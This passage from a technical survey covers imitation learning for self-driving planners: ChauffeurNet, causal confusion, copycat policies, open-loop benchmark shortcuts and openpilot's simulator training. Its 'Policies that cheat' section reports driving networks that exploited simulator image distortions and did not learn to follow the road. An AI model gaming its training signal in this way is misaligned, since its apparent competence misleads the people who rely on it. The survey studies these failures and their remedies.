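The filter removes curves that are too sharp, but ChauffeurNet deliberately keeps curves that run into a parked car or over a curb. Waymo's drivers had not staged crashes for training data, so without these curves the network would have had no such mistakes to be penalized for.

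### Penalties for where the car ends up

The imitation loss measures how far each waypoint is from its target. Bansal and colleagues added losses that measure what the car would hit or drive over. Let $B_k(x,y)$ be the network's probability that the car's body covers pixel $(x,y)$ at waypoint $k$. Let $\text{Obj}_k$ be 1 wherever another road user is at that moment, $\text{Road}$ be 1 on the road, and $\text{Path}$ be 1 inside a band, one car wide, along the target path. All three are 0 elsewhere. For a picture of $W$ by $H$ pixels, the penalties are

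$$L_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B_k\,\text{Obj}_k, \qquad L_{\text{road}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B_k\,(1-\text{Road}), \qquad L_{\text{path}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B_k\,(1-\text{Path}).$$

Each penalty adds up how much of the predicted car lies somewhere it should not. If the network gives a pixel an 80% chance of being under its own car, that pixel adds 0.8 to the collision sum when another vehicle is there and nothing when the space is free. The path penalty ignores timing, so it penalizes leaving the target path regardless of the car's speed. The researchers also trained the network to predict the movements of other road users and the area of the road, because they expected this to improve its driving.

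The collision penalty soon contributes almost nothing to training on ordinary recordings. The human drivers did not hit other cars, so once the network's predictions are close to the recordings, the predicted positions barely overlap with other cars. Perturbed paths that run through a parked car keep the penalty active throughout training.

In those examples, however, the imitation loss pulls the network toward a target that goes through the parked car while the collision penalty pushes it away. The authors' solution was *imitation dropout*. For each training example, something like a coin toss decides whether the imitation losses count at all:

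$$L = w_{\text{imit}} \sum L_{\text{imitation}} + w_{\text{env}} \sum L_{\text{environment}}, \qquad w_{\text{imit}} = 0 \text{ or } 1, \text{ each with probability } \tfrac12 .$$

The environment losses are the three penalties and the two extra prediction tasks. These losses alone could not train the network to drive, because none of the penalties, as written, is lower for a moving car than for one standing still in a safe place. The network has to learn how fast to go from the half of the examples that include the imitation losses.

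### Hiding the car's own past

The trail of past positions caused a different problem. In the recordings, a car that has been slowing for the last second is usually about to stop, so a network can predict the driver's next move quite well by extending the trail. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to stop at a stop sign only if the trail shows the car already slowing. When this network drives, the trail records its own driving. The car hasn't begun to slow, so the network doesn't brake, and the car never stops. This problem is called causal confusion, and two experiments examined it closely the following year.

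ChauffeurNet addressed this by erasing the trail in half of the training examples, leaving only the car's current position. In those examples, the network has to use the stop sign to predict the stop.

ChauffeurNet also reports tests of what the finished network was responding to. The network drove through 20 simulated scenarios with and without the stop signs drawn in, and 20 with and without other vehicles, and behaved correctly in all of them. But every version tested had trained with the hidden trails, so the experiments do not show how much hiding them contributed.

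### Five versions in simulation

Bansal and colleagues tested what the other ingredients contributed by adding them one at a time and letting each version drive in a closed-loop simulator. All five versions did well at stop signs, at red lights and in lane following, so *ChauffeurNet* (2018) concentrates on three harder situations. There were 20 runs of each, so 5% in the results is a single run.

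| Training | Parked car: passes / collides / gets stuck | Displaced start: recovers / gets stuck | Slow car ahead: slows down / collides / gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20% / 50% / 30% | 0% / 100% | 75% / 0% / 25% |
| With perturbed paths | 55% / 45% / 0% | 50% / 50% | 95% / 5% / 0% |
| With perturbed paths and environment losses | 40% / 60% / 0% | 50% / 50% | 95% / 5% / 0% |
| The same, imitation at half weight | 55% / 45% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
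| The same, with imitation dropout | 90% / 10% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 85% / 5% / 10% |

The displaced start is the most direct test for covariate shift. The car began off center and at an angle, approaching a bend at various speeds. The version trained only to imitate 60 days of good driving recovered in none of its 20 runs. Adding only perturbed paths to the training led to recovery in 10 runs, those with the lower starting speeds. This is cleaner evidence than Pomerleau's bicycle-path test because the two versions differ only in the perturbed paths.

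The parked car was harder. Perturbed paths stopped the network from getting stuck behind it, but collisions hardly changed, at 9 runs instead of 10. Adding the environment losses at full imitation weight produced 12 collisions. That increase is too small to show that the losses did harm, but they clearly didn't help. Only imitation dropout greatly reduced collisions, to 2, as one would expect if the imitation loss had been canceling the collision penalty. In some of these runs the car approached too fast to steer around the parked one, so even a perfect driver might not have scored 100%.

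Behind a slow car, imitation dropout did worse than halving the imitation weight. In two of the runs with the largest speed difference, the network tried to pass the slow car and grazed the left edge of the road. So no version was best at everything. The rates come from situations chosen because the versions differed there, so they shouldn't be read as failure rates for city driving.

Choosing between versions by an open-loop test would have selected the wrong one. On 10,000 held-out examples of ordinary driving, the network trained only by imitation predicted the human's path more accurately than the final version with imitation dropout, although it drove far worse.

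Waymo then put the final version in a Chrysler Pacifica minivan on its private test track. Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018), a blog post about the project, includes videos of the minivan following a curved lane, stopping at stop signs and making turns, but gives no failure rates. ChauffeurNet did not replace Waymo's existing planner, which combined machine learning with explicit reasoning. Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that their network was not yet fully competitive with conventional planners.

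### What synthetic mistakes leave out

Like image shifting, perturbing the path moves only the car, so the network learns to recover among road users who never react to the car. This matters most in situations like merging, where the right move depends on whether another driver will make room. Bansal and colleagues thought merging might need reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns by trial and error in simulation. They did not try reinforcement learning because, Waymo explained, the simulator would have needed accurate models of how other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians behave. Waymo used it in later work.

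The targets are also only a geometric guess at good driving. The fitted curve always returns smoothly to the recorded path at a fixed point. If the perturbation moves the car toward the middle of the street just before a parked truck, a sensible driver would stay there until they had passed the truck, but the curve may return to the recorded path before then.

Finally, the developer has to decide in advance which mistakes to simulate. DAgger collects the situations a policy gets into, whereas ChauffeurNet's training covered displacements of up to half a meter in each direction, whether or not the network tended to make such errors. The simulated mistakes included nothing like being in the wrong lane or stopping halfway across a junction.

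### Perturbation in later planners

Perturbing the car's position and leading it back is now common in planners that work from maps and boxes, but the added losses have been less popular. *Urban Driver* (2021) rebuilt ChauffeurNet as a baseline with the perturbations and without the added losses.

*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much perturbation helps. Zheng and colleagues trained their Diffusion Planner on nuPlan, a public collection of recorded driving with a closed-loop simulator that scores each planner from 0 to 100. They randomly shifted the car's current state and filled in a drivable path back to the recording, citing ChauffeurNet for the second step. The full system scored 89.19. It scored 83.78 with the shift but no path back, and 76.53 with neither.

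The same paper argues that training with extra safety losses creates conflicts between objectives and often leads to poor safety, which agrees with the parked-car results above. Its method instead applies similar measures of collision and leaving the road after training, while the planner is generating a path. The software nudges each plan toward lower values of these measures, and the developer can switch the nudging on or off without retraining.

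Later work has withheld more from the planner than ChauffeurNet did. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that giving a planner the car's past motion improved its open-loop scores but made its closed-loop driving significantly worse, and concluded that planners do not need it. Zheng and colleagues also removed the car's present speed, acceleration and rate of turn. Their planner scored best, at 89.19, without these inputs. It scored 82.90 when parts of them were hidden at random during training, which is closer to what ChauffeurNet did with the trail, and 78.65 when they were all kept.

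Planners that use camera images could not easily borrow the technique, because they need images of the view from the displaced car. Two projects from 2025 supplied that view in very different ways. *RAP* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) drew the scene as colored boxes and lines from the camera's point of view, without realistic textures or lighting, and trained the network to extract similar features from the drawings and from real images. Its planner came first on four public benchmarks. However, only about 8,500 of its more than 500,000 drawn examples had perturbed paths, so the rankings are weak evidence for the value of perturbation by itself.

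Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SimScale*, instead built realistic three-dimensional models of recorded streets and rendered new camera views from them, moving the car by as much as 2 meters sideways and 20 meters along the road. They partly accounted for other drivers' reactions by having the surrounding vehicles follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, though this rule does not capture how a driver decides whether to let someone in. On a benchmark of difficult scenes, training with reacting vehicles scored 44.4 for a smaller network and 46.7 for a larger one, compared with 43.7 and 45.6 for training with vehicles that replayed the recording. The gains are small, but they came from fewer examples (120,000 against 141,000).

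Tian and colleagues also tested whether training the car to return to the human's path works well. They compared it with training on targets from a rule-based planner that had full knowledge of the scene and could choose a different way out. The planner's targets gave better results except with small amounts of data. Returning to the recorded path helped less as examples were added, because all the examples from one scene led to the same place. For robot arms, Park and Lee's *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) loosens the target in another way. It perturbs the robot's sensed position and ties only the later part of the robot's plan to the demonstration, so the network can find its own way back.

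Planners trained on perturbed examples are still vulnerable to errors that persist. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) added random errors to the steering and acceleration commands of several planners in the nuPlan simulator. In the hardest version, each error lasted about half a second, roughly like a gust of crosswind. The Diffusion Planner's score fell from 89.87 to 52.90, even though it had been trained on perturbed states. In one run it drifted away from the lane center over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic. The score of CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, fell only from 93.87 to 87.08. CaRL's training included recovering from the results of its own actions, but it also rewarded much the same things that the benchmark scores, and Canevaro and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

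## Why a policy can copy the wrong signal: two experiments of 2019

ChauffeurNet's developers sometimes hid the car's past positions during training to prevent causal confusion. In 2019, de Haan and colleagues deliberately created this problem in simple control tasks and video games, then tried to correct it (*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*). The same year, Codevilla, López and colleagues encountered it while testing a cloned policy in simulated towns (*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*).

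Engineers had suspected the problem much earlier. In 2005, *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, by LeCun, Muller and colleagues, described the model truck after which NVIDIA later named DAVE-2. Its network had no memory and steered from one pair of images at a time, taken by a left and a right camera. Several images in a row would have made nearby obstacles easier to pick out, but the team decided against using them because people steer smoothly. The current rate of turn therefore predicts the next steering angle very well, and a network can work out that rate from two successive images. The team expected such a network to continue whatever turn it was already making, so that the robot "would simply turn in circles", but they report no test of this.

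### The brake light

The dashboard brake light example comes from de Haan and colleagues, who use it to compare two imaginary networks. One gets images that show the light, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but on the road only the second brakes when a pedestrian steps out. The first brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only once the car is braking.

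The authors draw the causes as a graph. Let $A_t$ be the driver's action at time $t$, and let $X_t$ be what the policy observes, split into separate parts. The previous moment influences every part of $X_t$, but only some parts influence $A_t$:

$$(X_{t-1},A_{t-1}) \to \text{pedestrian}_t \to A_t \qquad\qquad (X_{t-1},A_{t-1}) \to \text{brake light}_t$$

No arrow runs from the light to the driver's action, but the two are correlated in the recordings because the pedestrian who made the driver brake a tenth of a second ago is usually still there. When the policy drives, $A_{t-1}$ is its own action instead of the human's, so the light depends on what the policy just did, right or wrong. The light is then no longer a guide to what a good driver would do, though the pedestrian still is.

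Statisticians write this difference with a "do" operator. $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$ is how often the driver brakes when the light is on, and it is high. $P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$ is how often the driver would brake if someone switched the light on by hand. It is no higher than the usual rate of braking, since drivers do not brake because of the light.

Statistical analysis of the recordings can fail to identify the true causes of the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues showed this on MountainCar, a toy problem in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. They added the previous action to the inputs as a false cue. It carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action, almost as much as the stronger of the two true causes (0.707) and more than the weaker (0.377). After they took the previous moment into account, all three carried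 less than 0.03 bits, so a standard method would have ruled them all out as causes. This happened because the previous position, speed and action fully determine the current position and speed, which therefore add no information.

### One extra input in five tasks

De Haan and colleagues ran their main experiments on MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Programs trained by reinforcement learning supplied the expert demonstrations. In one version of each task, the policy also received the expert's previous action, as a digit drawn in the corner of the screen in the Atari games and as an extra number in the other two tasks. In the other version, the Atari images had no digit, and random noise replaced the extra number.

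Policies with and without the extra input both learned to predict the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies without the extra input approached the expert's score. Those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the digit predicted held-out actions better but played worse.

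Wang and colleagues ran a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They trained two driving networks that were identical except that only one received the car's past path as an input.

| Input | Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without past path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

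The collision counts vary too much to rely on alone, but the network with less information did better on all three driving measures and worse only on the open-loop measure.

### Finding the causes by trying them out

Since the recordings could not identify the causes, de Haan and colleagues turned to experiments. Their method works as follows:

1. Mark each of the $n$ inputs as a cause (1) or not (0). Each list of marks $G$ is a candidate graph, and there are $2^n$ of them.
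2. Train a single network for all the candidates. For each training example, draw a random $G$, set the inputs marked 0 to zero, and give the network both the remaining inputs and $G$ itself.
3. Test some candidates. Either let the policy for a given $G$ run through a whole episode and record its total reward, or collect the situations in which the candidates disagree most and ask the expert what to do there.
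4. Fit a weight to each input from the results, choose new candidates that favor the inputs with high weights, and repeat.

The weights keep the search manageable. Thirty inputs give more than a billion candidate graphs but only 30 weights.

Running episodes worked best, finding the true causes on MountainCar and Hopper and recovering most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. Asking the expert recovered part of the lost reward with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Randomly hiding inputs during training, as ChauffeurNet did with its trail, also helped on these two tasks, but less. This doesn't determine which inputs to remove, and the finished policy still receives them all.

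The games were harder because an image has no ready-made list of inputs. A second network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally with each number describing one thing, such as the position of the ball. Running episodes then removed the harm done by the digit in Pong and UpNDown, although the compression itself had reduced performance somewhat. Asking the expert did not work in the games at all. The method also depends on having cleanly separated inputs. Deliberately mixing MountainCar's inputs together lowered the reward from −137 to −145 when running episodes and from −140 to −165 when asking the expert.

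This remedy would be difficult to use on a car. Some candidate graphs leave out pedestrians, and scoring such a graph by its reward requires letting a policy that uses it drive. A developer would need a good simulator and a measure of good driving. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the remedy only in fairly simple synthetic settings.

### NoCrash and the car that stayed stopped

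Codevilla and colleagues worked closer to real driving, in the open-source simulator CARLA. Their policy, CILRS, received one forward camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", but no earlier images and no trail. The "expert" was a program with access to the exact positions of all vehicles and pedestrians. It supplied 100 hours of driving in one small town with 2.9 kilometers of road, though most of the experiments used only 10 hours. The researchers sometimes pushed the program's steering off course so that the recordings would include recoveries.

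CARLA's original benchmark counted a trip as successful if the car arrived, even if it had hit something on the way. On that benchmark's hardest task, CILRS succeeded 92% of the time in the training town and 90% in a new town with new weather. NoCrash, introduced with CILRS as a replacement, fails a trip at the first significant collision or when time runs out. Each test has 25 routes, with empty streets, regular traffic or dense traffic. In the training town, CILRS completed 97%, 83% and 42% of trips at the three traffic levels. In the new town and weather, it completed 90%, 56% and 24%, while an earlier cloned policy completed 24%, 13% and 2%. Running a red light does not end a trip, so all of these figures overstate how well the policies drove. CILRS ran 47% of red lights in the training conditions.

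Training the same network twice on the same data, with only the random starting weights and the order of the examples changed, could also produce policies that drove quite differently. One policy crashed into other vehicles more often, while another stopped more often for no good reason and ran out of time. Across 12 training runs, the estimated variation in success rate was 23% on empty streets and 42% in dense traffic. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, reduced this to 4% and 38%. So in dense traffic, a single training run of each of two methods is weak evidence of which is better.

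More data often failed to help. The authors trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours, and most of their best results came from 10. The failures in one set of tests suggest why:

| NoCrash test | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Out of time, 10 h | Out of time, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty streets, training conditions | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Empty streets, new town, familiar weather | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
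| Empty streets, new town and weather | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |
| Regular traffic, new town and weather | 56.7% | 42.7% | 6.0% | 28.0% |

On empty streets in the new town and weather, the policy trained on 100 hours hit things on fewer trips than the one trained on 10 hours (2.7% against 5.3%), and its failures came from not reaching the destination. Codevilla and colleagues call this the *inertia problem*, in which the car stops, for example at a red light, and never starts again. They counted a trip as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least the last eight seconds, and found these failures became more common as the training data grew.

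A policy can easily learn from the recordings to stay stopped whenever its speed is zero. Suppose the expert waits 30 seconds at a red light and the log has ten frames a second. The car is stationary in 300 frames, and the right action is to stay stopped in all but the last. A policy that follows this rule gets 299 of the 300 right, or 99.7%, without using the traffic light. But when the same policy drives the car, it never moves again after it first stops, because its speed stays at zero.

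More hours of driving in the same town add many more frames of waiting for each additional start. But more data didn't always make the policy worse. In the new town with familiar weather, the policy trained on 100 hours did slightly better and got stuck less often. Without ImageNet pretraining, 100 hours gave the highest success rates, although inertia failures still rose with more data. More data did the clearest harm when both the town and the weather were unfamiliar, where one would expect a network to have the most trouble interpreting the scene and to rely on the car's speed instead.

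As a partial remedy, CILRS was also trained to estimate the car's speed from the camera image. This encouraged the image-processing layers to detect cues related to speed, such as free space ahead and the color of the traffic light, so the policy depended less on the speedometer. In the new town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still stopped and never restarted.

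### Removing the previous action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the most common version of this fault in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. A *copycat* policy works out the expert's previous action from recent observations and repeats it. To test for this on six simulated robots, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the expert's on all six robots, and on Hopper the prediction error was about one-eighth as large. One cloned robot kept its knee straight when it should have bent it and fell over, and some never started moving from rest.

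In their remedy, the policy has an encoder, which turns the observations into a summary $e_t$, and a decoder $F$, which outputs the action based on $e_t$. A second network $D$ is trained to predict the expert's previous action from $e_t$, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction harder.

Removing every trace of the previous action would go too far, because the right action now is often the same as the last one. Wen and colleagues therefore also tell the opponent the correct current action $a_t$. The opponent gains nothing from information about $a_{t-1}$ that $a_t$ already contains, so the encoder has no reason to remove it. The encoder removes only what is left over. With $L$ for the prediction error, the training problem is

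$$\min_{e,F}\ \max_{D}\ \ L\big(F(e_t),\,a_t\big)\;-\;\alpha\, L\big(D(e_t,a_t),\,a_{t-1}\big),$$

together with a penalty on the total amount of information in the summary. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the opponent matters.

On Hopper, the average reward rose from 293 for plain cloning to 1,086, while the expert scored 1,780. On a two-legged walker, it rose from 592 to 1,296, while the expert scored 2,428. A simulated humanoid barely improved, from 565 to 671, far below its expert's 4,963. Randomly hiding past observations did worse than plain cloning on five of the six robots. Wen and colleagues note that this method suits tasks where the misleading signal is one separate input, but in their tasks it was spread across the whole past observation.

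On Hopper, the policy trained with the opponent but without the information penalty had more than ten times the error of plain cloning in predicting the expert's actions, yet it earned more than twice the reward. A developer choosing by an open-loop test would have rejected it. This work has so far been of little use for cameras, because the robots' inputs were joint positions, and Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement in tasks that used images.

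### Confounding or covariate shift?

Spencer and colleagues agree that these failures happen but think "causal confusion" misdescribes them. A true confounder is a hidden common cause of the policy's inputs and the expert's actions. In the brake-light graph, the common cause is the previous moment, which the recordings contain. They looked for a hidden cause in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues and found none. If the recordings contain everything relevant and cover every combination of inputs, then $P(A_t \mid do(X_t))$ and $P(A_t \mid X_t)$ are equal, and cloning produces the right policy given unlimited data.

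On this view, the failure is covariate shift made worse by feedback. A policy with limited data or too simple a form will make some errors, and if it relies on the previous action, it makes them when the driver changes what they are doing. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes once by mistake at a yellow light. The braking becomes part of the car's next input, which leads to more braking.

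At the red light, "stay stopped if already stopped" and "go on green" predict different actions only in the one frame in 300 in which the driver pulls away. When the training data contains few such frames, ignoring the traffic light adds almost nothing to the training loss, but a cloned policy can learn to go on green if it has enough of them and a network able to use them.

The two diagnoses therefore differ most in what they predict about more data. If a policy has picked the wrong cause, as de Haan and colleagues argue, further recordings in which the false cue works just as well give it little reason to change. For Spencer and colleagues the answer depends on which of their three regimes a problem belongs to, and a hidden cause would be a fourth case:

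| Situation | What more recordings of the same kind do | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy": the policy can match the expert exactly | Drive the error toward zero | A more flexible network |
| "Goldilocks": it cannot, but the recordings cover every situation it will reach | Leave some error, which grows with the length of the drive | Reweighting the recordings, using a simulator |
| "Hard": it cannot, and the recordings miss some of those situations | Leave errors that can compound | Going back to the expert, as in DAgger |
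| A hidden cause affects both the observations and the expert | Leave the fault in place, even with unlimited data | Experiments, or a sensor that reveals the cause |

Spencer and colleagues support their view with experiments on seven standard control tasks. With 25 demonstrations each, plain cloning scored close to the expert on most of them. On Hopper, for example, cloning scored 3,258 and the expert 3,554. They also report that cloning did reasonably well when they used better optimization and different networks to repeat experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found it weak. But Wen and colleagues had hidden the robots' velocities, and cloning did badly on their version of Hopper. A car's cameras also miss things, such as what is behind a parked van, so driving resembles Wen and colleagues' tasks more than Spencer and colleagues' seven.

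The NoCrash results count against treating driving as an easy case, since ten times the data sometimes made the policy much worse. They don't settle the rest of the argument, because CILRS had only a single image, while the program it copied had the position of everything. CILRS therefore could not have matched the program exactly, and may have lacked some of the information that made the program brake. The extra 90 hours also came from the same few streets. A fairer test of Spencer and colleagues' view would add recordings with many more starts from rest, in many more places. The practical advice is similar under both diagnoses, which is to change the data or let the policy drive rather than log more of the same.

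### Good scores without cameras

The same shortcut affected one of the most widely used tests of driving policies. nuScenes is a public collection of about 1,000 short recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. Researchers commonly use it as an open-loop test of how closely a planner predicts the next three seconds of the human's path. (Papers call the distance "L2 error", and it is close to the average displacement error defined earlier.)

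In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues tested a planner that used no cameras or lasers. Its input was 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 meters, compared with 0.37 meters for VAD, a leading camera-based planner that also received the car's motion, and 1.03 meters for UniAD, another well-known camera-based planner.

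With only the past positions, the blind planner's error was 0.97 meters. Adding acceleration cut it to 0.49, adding velocity to 0.35, and adding the command to 0.29. The command reveals a little of the human's future path, because the benchmark's users compute it from the recording, as "left" or "right" if the human ended up more than two meters to that side three seconds later. The blind planner collided slightly more often than VAD in this test, at 0.19% against 0.14%, but the difference amounts to two or three cases out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call their planner an impractical toy and meant it as a criticism of the test.

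Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, looked at what the camera-based planners were using. "Ego status" is the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn. They found that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving more or less straight ahead, where continuing at the current speed is usually right. A rule that does only this had an error of 0.83 meters, better than versions of UniAD (1.03) and VAD (1.25) that received no ego status. They then took the version of VAD that did receive it and tampered with its inputs:

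| Change to VAD's input | Average error | Plans that hit another road user | Plans that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

With blank images, VAD could not detect any objects, but its plans were on average only 9 centimeters further from the human's. The blank images also raised both kinds of collision by half or more, so they did more harm than the first column alone shows. Any planner given half its real speed as input should plan to cover less ground, so the speed results are less damning than they look.

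Li and colleagues introduced the measure in the last column because the usual ones ignored whether a plan stayed on the road. When they trained a simple camera-based planner to recognize the road layout as well, its plans hit the road edge less often (2.60% instead of 4.26%), but its average error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 meters. On turns, the same change cut collisions with other road users from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns made up only 13% of the test, so this benefit did not show in the average.

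A car's speed limits where it can be in three seconds, so speed is a valid cue, unlike a brake light. It becomes a shortcut in the open-loop test because the past motion in every example comes from a good human driver, and a planner that extends that motion scores well. The test doesn't measure what happens when the past motion comes from the planner's own driving.

### Newer planners

Researchers still report nuScenes scores, though Yang and colleagues advise treating open-loop results only as supplementary evidence of driving quality. A recent planner depends less on the direct use of ego status. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *MOVER* that adding it reduced their planner's average error by 9%, from 0.55 to 0.50 meters, whereas adding it had cut VAD's error by about half. This is encouraging, but the planner may still rely on the car's motion, because even the version without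 direct ego status receives motion data earlier, when the software combines the camera images into a view from above. Blanking the cameras would be a better test of this reliance, but the paper does not report doing so.

In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a different false cue, objects that could not affect the car. They took SparseDrive, a planner trained by imitation, removed one detected object at a time from its internal list, and measured how far the plan moved. Separately, they used each object's position, speed and type to calculate whether it could affect the car. On average, relevant objects influenced the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. But in some frames, an irrelevant object, such as one well off the road, moved the plan as much as a relevant one.

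Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed SparseDrive's open-loop scores by less than 0.1 meters, so the usual error measure would hardly reveal the problem. However, the audit uses a formula to classify objects as irrelevant, and a human driver might reasonably slow down for some of them. The audit also doesn't test the model while it is driving, so it doesn't show that these influences cause accidents.

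The Diffusion Planner did better in closed-loop tests when it was not given the car's current speed, acceleration and rate of turn, which is the clearest recent sign that information about the car's own motion still misleads planners.

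## openpilot: turning fleet recordings into a simulator

The company comma.ai sells a $999 device that drivers attach to the windshield of their own car. The device has cameras and a computer, and it plugs into the car's electronics. It runs openpilot, driver-assistance software that steers and, on some car models, accelerates and brakes. The driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The company publishes openpilot's code and explains its training methods in papers and release notes, which is rare for a driving policy sold to the public.

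Customers' devices upload video and sensor logs from ordinary trips. From these, comma trains a new policy, which it sends back to the cars in a software update. An early version was trained on more than 5,000 hours of driving from over 3,000 users in more than 40 countries. By 2026 comma was using about 41,700 hours (2.5 million minutes), nearly 30 times as much as ChauffeurNet had. But a policy trained by directly cloning these recordings can't stay in its lane.

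### Ten seconds of highway driving

The company's first policy predicted the steering angle from a camera image, and a controller turned the wheel to that angle. Founder George Hotz recalls in *Imitation Learning* (geohot, 2023) that the policy drove for maybe ten seconds on a highway before drifting to one side of the lane. Such a model is easy to train and can have very low error on held-out recordings.

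Hotz explains the drift by adding up the errors. Suppose the policy acts five times a second, and each error moves the car sideways. If every error is 1 centimeter to the left, the car is 50 centimeters off after ten seconds. If the errors are random, with a typical size of 1 centimeter, they partly cancel, and the typical offset grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 7 centimeters after ten seconds and 55 after ten minutes. The offset keeps growing in both cases, but it grows faster when the errors are correlated, and Hotz adds that real errors almost always are.

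The car needs a correction that works against the accumulated error. If each step removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the current offset $x_t$, then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \varepsilon_t .$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the constant leftward error moves the car at most 10 centimeters off center, and the random errors typically move it no more than 2 or 3 centimeters.

Cloning tends not to learn this correction, and comma's engineers illustrate why with a thought experiment. A driver in the middle of a long, straight lane will most likely continue straight, and so will a driver 10 centimeters off center, since 10 centimeters is not worth correcting. A policy that predicts both drivers accurately has an $\alpha$ close to zero. This is a little different from the covariate shift that Ross and Bagnell analyzed, because the recordings contain plenty of cars 10 centimeters off center, and the policy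 drifts even though it copies people correctly. Hotz's model did show some tendency to avoid crossing the lane line, which fits this explanation, because people correct their steering when they get close to the line.

In the first version of openpilot, a second network provided the correction by estimating where the left and right lane lines were. Software subtracted a multiple of their average position from the steering angle, which pulled the car toward the middle of the lane. This worked, but lane lines have no clear definition, and cars have no sensor that measures them as one measures the steering angle. People at comma called lanes the company's "original sin" and spent years trying to remove them from openpilot.

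### Driving inside a recording

To teach recovery without lane lines, comma's engineers let the policy drive inside the recordings. They released the first policy trained this way in 2021. The training works as follows:

1. The policy receives a frame of recorded video and plans a trajectory.
2. The control software turns the plan into a steering angle, and a simple physics model calculates where the car would go. Added noise, such as steering lag, pushes it further off the recorded path.
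3. Software redraws the next frame as the camera would have seen it from the new position.
4. The training target is the path the human drove, measured from the new position.
5. The cycle repeats from there.

ALVINN and DAVE-2 trained on separate shifted images, whereas in the simulator each displacement results from the policy's earlier actions. The policy therefore trains on situations that its own actions produce, as in DAgger, but the recording supplies the labels, so no expert has to. geohot (2021) stresses in *an architecture for life* that this involves no reward function. The target is still the human's path, though it no longer always starts at the center of the car. In the thought experiment, the policy that is 10 centimeters off center now has a target that leads back to the middle.

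The first simulator warped each image as if everything in it lay flat on the road. Later ones used a depth map, which gives an estimated distance for every pixel. Let $u$ be a pixel's coordinates with a 1 appended, $d$ its distance, and $K$ a matrix describing the camera. If the displaced camera differs from the original by a rotation $R$ and a shift $t$, the same point appears in the new image at

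$$u' \sim K\left(R\,d\,K^{-1}u + t\right),$$

where $\sim$ means that one divides by the last coordinate to get a pixel position. Software then fills in whatever the original camera could not see. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, call this reprojective simulation. They used it to train openpilot's steering from version 0.8.15 and its speed control from version 0.9.0.

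### Policies that cheat

Policies trained in the first simulator drove well there but failed in real cars. Like DAVE-2's successors, these "cheaters", as the engineers called them, had learned to locate the human's path from distortions in the image instead of from the road. Real camera images have none of these distortions, so in real cars the policies always behaved as if they were already on the ideal path and never corrected their mistakes.

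NVIDIA's remedy, training on the middle of the lane, was no use to a company trying to stop relying on lanes. Making the simulator's images perfect seemed incredibly hard, so comma tried to prevent the policy from detecting the flaws:

1. Train a vision network by plain cloning on ordinary, unwarped recordings. It reduces each image $o$ to a list of numbers $z$, from which a second network predicts the human's path.
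2. During this training, add a penalty for the amount of information in $z$.
3. Freeze the vision network, and train a new policy in the simulator that receives only $z$.

With the penalty, the loss in the first stage has the form

$$L = L_{\text{path}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid o)\,\big\|\,p(z)\big).$$

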